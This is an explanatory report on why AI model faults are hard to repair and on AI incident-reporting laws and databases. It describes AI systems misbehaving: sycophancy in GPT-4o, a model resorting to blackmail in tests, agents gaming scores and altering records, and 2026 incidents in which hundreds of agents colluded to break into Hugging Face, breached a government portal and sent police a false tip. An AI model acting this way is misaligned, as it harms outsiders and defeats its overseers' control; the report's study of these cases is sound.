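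Changes to training act closer to the cause of a fault, but they can come too late for the next model. OpenAI's models developed a mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company traced to training connected with an optional "Nerdy" personality. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered the training data, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than the previous model, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Because the model still had the habit, OpenAI treated the symptom by adding a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports.

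### Why a model is harder to repair than other products

Engineers can rarely check a repaired model by repeating the input that caused the failure, as they can with ordinary software. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a harmful answer once and a good one the next time. If a fault appears in one reply in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 clean replies to be reasonably sure that the rate has fallen, by the rule of three also used in drug trials, and that result covers only the wording she tested.

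A tendency to flatter users is spread across a model's weights, so developers can't remove it by correcting a single line of code. A system prompt can tell the model not to flatter, but the tendency remains. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point about GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The model also changes while keeping its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and later admitted that it had said too little in the release notes. A complaint about "GPT-4o" could therefore refer to any of several versions. A drug's molecule stays the same, and an airline records each part it replaces, so investigators in those fields can establish what a person used.

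A developer's repair may not work in products that deployers build on its model. A company that builds a tutoring service on somebody else's model writes its own system prompt, so the service doesn't change when the developer edits the prompt of its own chatbot. A change to the weights does reach the service once the company moves to the new version, but the company's instructions may bring the fault back or conflict with the repair, and the developer cannot test the new version with every deployer's instructions.

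A developer loses most of these options once it has published the model's weights. It can release a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies people already have or make them switch. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator named Roetzer on the GPT-4o case: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." A regulator could order companies to stop offering the faulty version in public services, much as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. It would have far more trouble reaching private copies, because nobody knows how many there are or where they are. Testing before release matters more for open models, because the first version may stay in use indefinitely.

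### The GPT-4o update, day by day

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the testers who doubted the update belonged to the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They thought the updated version flattered people and prolonged conversations too readily. But OpenAI had tried a few candidate versions on some users, who were more likely to return daily to this version, and its managers gave that result more weight than the testers' doubts.

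| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update | 0 |
| 25 April | The release is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman agrees with a user who calls the model "yes-man like" | 1 |
| 26–27 April | Users post examples of flattery, Altman calls recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", and OpenAI edits the system prompt late on Sunday night | 2–3 |
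| 28 April | OpenAI begins the rollback | 4 |
| 29 April | The rollback reaches free users first and then everyone, and OpenAI publishes its first explanation | 5 |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second explanation | 8 |

Users detected much of the problem. *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (The Star, 2025) records a reply from Altman on the 25th, two days before OpenAI concluded that the update was behaving badly. Some examples were funny, but others were alarming. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes the chatbot encouraging a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that every user had the older version by late on the 29th.

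OpenAI's second explanation was more specific than its first about the role of user feedback. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may have worsened the problem for some users.

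This account also helps explain why the user trial did not reveal the fault. Training had pushed the model towards answers people liked, and the trial then measured whether people liked its answers, so a flattering model would do well because of its fault. OpenAI's safety tests could not make up for this, because the ones that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

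OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and poor reliability block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. These promises address both the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers. But outsiders can check a published test score more easily than a promise to act on testers' judgement.

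The rollback was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was itself one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had complained about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The worst version was gone within a week, but a model less balanced than OpenAI wanted remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, more than three months later.

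Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users complained that the new model was cold. In October Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company began to let customers choose a friendlier personality. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. A repair that makes a product less appealing may not last if the company judges success by how much people use the product.

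### Three faults that took weeks to find

Anthropic had nearly the opposite experience in August and September 2025. Its faults were in the systems that ran its models, not in what the models had learned, so engineers could correct them with ordinary software changes. They just had great difficulty finding them. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives Anthropic's account of the three faults:

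- From 5 August, the service sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread its traffic made it worse, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, and the correction reached the last platform by the 18th.
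- From 25 August, a wrongly configured server setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.
- In late August, new code exposed an older fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the company's chips. The system sometimes discarded the word that the model rated most likely. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this fault with a workaround in December 2024, and removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the problem.

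Anthropic took 30 days to correct the first fault, whereas OpenAI began rolling back its GPT-4o update after four. GPT-4o's flattery appeared everywhere at once and looked much the same to all users. Anthropic's faults overlapped, affected different models and produced different symptoms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and the company had no good way to match complaints with recent technical changes.

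Anthropic's tests also failed to show the decline. Small faults can be hard to detect because they may lower a test score by less than it typically varies by chance. If a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance typically moves its score by about 1.3 points. A fault that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower the score by only 0.6 points. A fault that ruined 16% would lower it by nearly 13 points, which is easy to see, but only if the test questions take the same route through the system as users' requests. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

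Even after engineers had found the causes, it was hard to tell who was affected. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second fault had also affected another model, Opus 3.

Anthropic traced later complaints about Claude Code to three changes made in March and April 2026. One was the instruction to write shorter replies. Another was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed this fault, which lasted 15 days. The third change reduced how long the model reasoned by default, and Anthropic reversed it after 34 days and many complaints. These faults were in the product rather than the servers, so they don't show that the earlier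 repairs had failed. But Anthropic's tests again did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

### Does the repair work outside the test?

Training on examples can produce a model that behaves well only in situations like the examples. Anthropic encountered this problem in a test where a model, acting as an agent in an invented company, could resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Training on very similar situations greatly reduced the blackmail, but Anthropic warns in a text reposted by MarketNews that such improvements might not carry over to different situations.

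The content of the examples also mattered. ice-ice-bear (2026), a technology blog, summarises an experiment in which examples of the model refusing to misbehave cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the researchers added the model's reasons for refusing to the same examples, the rate fell to 3%. In another experiment, they trained the model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. According to Claw Times, 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a short piece of text) worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test, and the model also did better on assessments unrelated to its training.

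Another Anthropic experiment helps explain why reasons make a difference. Researchers first trained models differently about their values, then trained them all on identical examples of cheese preferences. Each model extended the examples to new topics, such as art and transport, in line with the values from its earlier training. Models can generalize differently from the same examples, and a developer who checks only the examples would not notice.

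The repair ended blackmail in the test, where every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, but it did not make agents trustworthy in general. Later work by Anthropic found that, in simulated workplaces, agents from the leading developers altered records or hid a change to computer code.

### AI agents repair ten failures in small models

In the largest of these experiments, AI agents looked for repairs themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures with established tests, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. They assigned each failure to one of five open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, small by current standards. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained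 the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with one another.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five tests at once. The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each repair covered:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap to 1.00. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed on each test and takes the root (the cube root for three tests). If a repair closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 54%, but the geometric mean is 19%. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving scores on the easy tests alone.

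For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. Chen and colleagues then used an audit called Petri, in which one AI model talks to the repaired model and tries to provoke the failure, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Most repaired models did better than the originals, but the repairs were often partial. The deception score, for example, fell from 7.5 to 5.7.

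The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. But the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead will have been luck.

Sycophancy was harder to repair than deception. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception and 26% for sycophancy. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with limits on what the agents could change:

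| What the agents could use | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Plain training on public examples | 6.0% |
| Plain training on any examples | 4.5% |
| Any examples, plus training the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Changing the training objective helped far more than freely choosing the examples. Each line comes from one search on one small model, so the small difference between the first two may be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a developer who responds to sycophancy by collecting more examples of frank answers may see little improvement.

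### What the repairs damaged

Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But their instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so a repair could lower the score by about 11 points and still pass. The score fell in all ten selected repairs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if the repairs had no effect, all ten scores would fall in only about one in 1,000 experiments. Because the repairs shared test questions and some starting models, the real probability is higher than that, but the most likely explanation is still that the repairs did some damage.

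A model can also look safer because it refuses to help. In one set of experiments, the agents used a single test while trying to make a model refuse more harmful requests. Some methods scored very well on that test, but the worst of them left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. A second check on harmless requests caught this.

Working with a single test also made one repair look more successful than it was. A team of agents closed 71% of the gap on its only test for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. On two other tests of the same failure, the repair closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other.

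Repairing one failure can also make another worse, though it is possible to repair several together. In two week-long runs on larger open models, the agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. The researchers rejected any version that got worse on one of them, refused too much, produced nonsense or showed more awareness of being tested. About a fifth of the smaller model's versions and two-fifths of the larger model's versions failed these checks. The average harm score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one.

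Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported repair. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about honest mistakes. They argue that much safety research involves judgements that are hard to check, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then be confident in a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures with good tests, but agents like these have no score to improve where no test exists.

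The method may also work on the models people use. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 examples. The repaired model's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether such repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. So a developer that updates its model every few months would have to retest for old faults after each update, as well as look for new ones.

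## What do today's AI incident rules and databases catch?

Several governments now require AI developers to report certain incidents, but the American laws cover only disasters and a few events that might lead to one. Public databases accept reports of much smaller events, but most of their entries come from the news. The best-known AI agent incidents of 2026 did too little damage to clearly trigger the American laws, and people outside the companies often heard about them weeks or months afterward.

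### Who has to report, to whom and how soon

Three American states have passed laws on incidents with frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois passed SB 315 later that year. The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for the most powerful general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

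| Rule | Applies from | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
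| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Postponed with the other high-risk rules | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities |

All three states give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York uses the same test. Like carmakers under the federal order on crashes, developers in those two states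 can't wait until they finish investigating to report.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

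The same paper states that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had made AI incident reporting compulsory. China is a partial exception. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but they set no fixed deadline and cover illegal content rather than injuries. China's cybersecurity rules also require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, whether or not AI was involved. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry, but it sets no deadline for reporting each incident.

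*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the United States has no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI agents that break out of their test environments. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June, would define kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting.

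### How serious an incident has to be

The state laws share a definition. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly and the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
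- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Only the fourth trigger can apply before anyone is harmed, and the developer has to judge whether the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe, which leaves the developer considerable room to decide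 that it has nothing to report.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system can cause the harm directly or indirectly, and one victim is enough. If a teenager in France died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the developer might have to report the death, although it could dispute whether the chatbot contributed. The developer would probably not have to report the same death in California, because it would not have lost control of its model in the sense the law seems to intend.

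The penalties also differ. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

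Few outsiders will see the reports that the states receive, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. The states instead plan yearly summaries without company names. California's are due from January 2027 and New York's from 2028. Illinois's would begin in 2029 under the version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber sent to the other. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November 2026, so California's first summary may contain very little. Secrecy may encourage developers to report more candidly, but other developers won't learn about a fault their own systems might have unless an official chooses to tell them or the summary describes it in enough detail.

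### What public databases collect

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of harm from AI. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes. The database records alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, so its scope is far broader than that of any of the laws. Volunteers can submit incidents, and editors decide which to include. It held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026.

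The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that finds incidents in news stories, mostly automatically. It was adding about 330 reports a month when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, also has a site where companies can confidentially share information about attacks on AI systems.

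Because these databases depend heavily on the news, they favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues note. A chatbot that gives slightly worse financial advice to a million people is unlikely to be reported. The databases' totals, like counts of drug reaction reports, can also rise because AI is used more widely or gets more press attention.

A single entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, one of them based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the entries represented two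 conversations for 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025. Neither the rise in entries nor the rise in estimated conversations measures how much more dangerous chatbots became. The estimate grew much faster largely because OpenAI and others had published broader information.

Companies could supply much better data than journalists can. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he had hoped companies would contribute their own incidents to a shared system, but after eight years they mostly have not. He blames fear of lawsuits. Many companies keep complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing it as harm. McGregor suggests that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, because governments have experience with these and companies are less likely to resist. This would leave out the harms alleged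 in the chatbot lawsuits, which are not security incidents.

### Four incidents out of 307

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have another reason to disclose incidents, because they must tell investors about matters important to the business. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often AI incidents appear in companies' filings to investors. Of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026, they could confidently link 307 to listed American companies, 21 in all. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events from the following 12 months.

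| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language concerned both the technology involved and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. An investor who read a warning that self-driving cars carry risks, for example, would not learn from it that one of the company's cars had hit somebody.

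The search probably didn't miss many disclosures. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed to have no specific disclosure, and found no disclosures they had missed. A second review moved one incident from the second row of the table to the first, which would make the count five instead of four. But the sample is not very representative, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and the study left out 243 incidents involving private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

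Chincholikar and Chawla do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A company has to disclose an event only if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a chatbot's bad answer seldom affects Alphabet's profits. Most of the incidents that appeared in filings had cost the company money or led to formal legal action. The costs included about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise. Two of the 42 most severe incidents appeared in filings, compared with four of the 215 least severe. With so few disclosures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

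*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applied an easier test to 1,901 incidents by checking whether companies' securities filings mentioned the type of risk involved, even if they did not mention the incident. With risks grouped into seven broad categories, 42% of incidents had no match. When a mention of any AI harm counted, 26% had none. Almost half of the matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. An engineer looking for faults to avoid would learn almost nothing from these filings, though they may help investors judge a company's finances.

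### A broader definition that nobody has to use

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agencies treat the attacker's instructions as the main cause.

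The agencies define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Their reporting stage consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Coordinating with affected parties matters because the state laws and the AI Act require reports to go to public authorities, not to the organisation whose system an agent entered. Data breach laws can require a company to tell the victims, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported agent attacks did not expose personal data.

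### Testing the rules on 2026

The table compares four incidents from 2026 with the definitions. The answers marked "probably" are judgements based on the wording of the rules, not official decisions.

| Incident | Dates | State laws | EU Article 55 | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Happened in July; outside investigation published on 26 August | Not covered, according to California officials | Unclear, but OpenAI reported it | Probably covered |
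| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Government told about a month after discovery | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Sent in July, detected in late September, police told in early October | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications | Submitted in May and August, made public in October | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |

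Even the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious of the four, did not meet California's threshold, according to state officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably not have covered it either. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. On 4 December, however, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was still planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

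OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in to the AI Office. The break-in did not kill or injure anyone, and it arguably caused none of the other harms in the EU's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, whose five-day deadline for serious breaches seems to fit the case better. The agents were also taking part in a test, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

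In the Australian case, OpenAI knew for a month that one of its agents had breached the Medicare portal before it told the government, by emailing an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its first findings before it finished investigating. If a 15-day deadline had applied, the company would have missed it by about two weeks. But a report to California's emergency office might not have reached anyone in Australia, which, according to Mengesha and colleagues, had no AI reporting law of its own in May 2026.

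In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Every deadline in the state laws starts when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe it happened. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours could save at most 12 days, much less than the time the tip went unnoticed.

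Developers can't rely on automatic monitoring to notice every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. The Philadelphia police could have noticed that the tip was false, but they may have had no way to know that an AI model had sent it or which company to call.

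The visa applications did the least damage. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete applications through a live State Department website. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. It made the episode public in October, about five months after the first applications, along with several other unintended actions from its tests.

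Several of these incidents happened during testing, before the model was released to the public. Google's Gemini was also in pre-release testing, run by an outside laboratory, when it hacked three companies. Google disclosed this nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An agent that can reach the internet can hurt outsiders during the tests meant to find its faults before they do harm. The state laws cover models that a developer uses only internally, but they missed these incidents because their thresholds for harm are so high. The AI Act may miss them because it exempts research.

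These incidents can't show whether voluntary disclosure works well enough, because they all eventually became public and any that companies kept secret would be missing. California's suit alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only some of its incidents. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent cases from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached, even though several places already had reporting laws.

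### What an outside investigation added

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

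A short report to a state office would probably have omitted this. California's form covers the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. To prevent a similar attack, a developer also needs to know whether one agent acted alone or hundreds cooperated, because limiting what each agent can do may not be enough if agents can combine their efforts.

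METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed. Unlike the NTSB after a plane crash, it could not compel anyone to answer questions or hand over records. GovAI judged that the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited, and it recommends making independent investigations compulsory after serious incidents. METR's investigation also covered only one break-in, so it could not establish how often OpenAI lost control of agents in other tests.

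### Near misses and small harms

Aviation authorities had records of thousands of close encounters before the 2025 collision over Washington. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, and the state laws include them only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, but it relies largely on news reports, which rarely cover close calls inside companies.

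If a firewall stopped an agent from entering another company's network, the developer would not have to report the attempt to New York or the EU unless something else made it serious. Under the federal practices, it might be a control incident or a near miss, depending on which limits the agent had already broken, and the developer could report it voluntarily. Other developers would benefit from knowing about the attempt, since the same behaviour might succeed against a weaker firewall. But as Hoefer points out, a candid report would be useful to a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer.

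If companies reported every close call, officials could have trouble finding the important ones, because a large developer may run thousands of agents at once and each blocked action would produce a report. The federal practices recommend that companies set criteria for scoring the severity of incidents and near misses. Without a common scale, one company might report hundreds of trivial events while another reports none.

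Harms spread across many people are even less likely to reach an authority. A chatbot whose bad medical advice seriously injured 50 people a week, each in a separate conversation, would harm 2,600 people a year. But the state laws count deaths and injuries from a single incident, and separate conversations probably wouldn't count as one. In the EU, each injury could be a serious incident, but only if the developer heard about it and could connect it to the chatbot.

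The EU's rule wouldn't cover smaller harms either. Most of the harm from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was probably too slight for anyone to report individually. If a model's bad financial advice cost ten million people $20 each, the total loss would be $200 million. No single loss would count as serious harm to property, and the total would be only a fifth of the states' threshold.

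## How could harms from a model with hundreds of millions of users be detected and traced?

To find a harm spread across many conversations, somebody has to recognise individual cases, connect them and work out whether a particular version of the model caused them. The developer has the conversations but rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards. Families and doctors may know what happened but often have not read the conversations.

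### Who can see what

Users quickly notice faults that spoil their work. Before Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with Claude Code in April 2026, several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Complaints are much weaker evidence about harms that users enjoy or do not recognise. For example, a user is unlikely to report a chatbot for convincing him that he is a prophet.

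Clinicians and schools can notice harm in people who would never complain. A psychiatrist may learn that a patient's delusions grew worse over weeks of late-night conversations with a chatbot, and a school counsellor may hear similar stories from several pupils. They also know something about the person's earlier life, which helps them judge whether something else caused the harm. But they have to think to ask about chatbots, and the patient may not know which version was involved. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes an encouraging precedent from medicine, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators called RADAR. It investigated individual cases of suspected drug reactions and found some problems sooner than the FDA did alone.

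A deployer knows what its product is for and often whether it worked. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs simulated customer conversations before it changes its AI agents. A batch of 100 takes under ten minutes, and the simulations have caught agents failing to use their tools properly. Nubank still checks live customer outcomes before it decides what to deploy. With an open model, deployers may be the only companies that can see a failure, which is why Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain (*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026). But most deployers are too small to recognise a rare harm. If a harm occurs once in a million user-weeks, a tutoring service with 20,000 weekly users will see about one case a year.

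Developers can also have AI models review conversations in bulk. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether the chatbot did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the macro deleted all the data. This method can find such faults without anyone writing a test for them in advance. But because it starts from unhappy users, it will probably miss flattery, which can do harm while keeping the user happy.

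Outside researchers can test several developers' models and publish results that a company might prefer to keep private. They can recruit volunteers to share their conversations, but they usually can't see the developer's logs or find out how many people used each version of a model.

### People still catch what monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides rare figures on who notices AI faults first. It examined incidents in Microsoft's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automatic monitors detected the rest, but 11.0% of the incidents they raised in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services.

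Some of this gap may close as the technology matures. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other services. Detecting that a fluent answer is wrong is much harder than detecting that a server has stopped responding.

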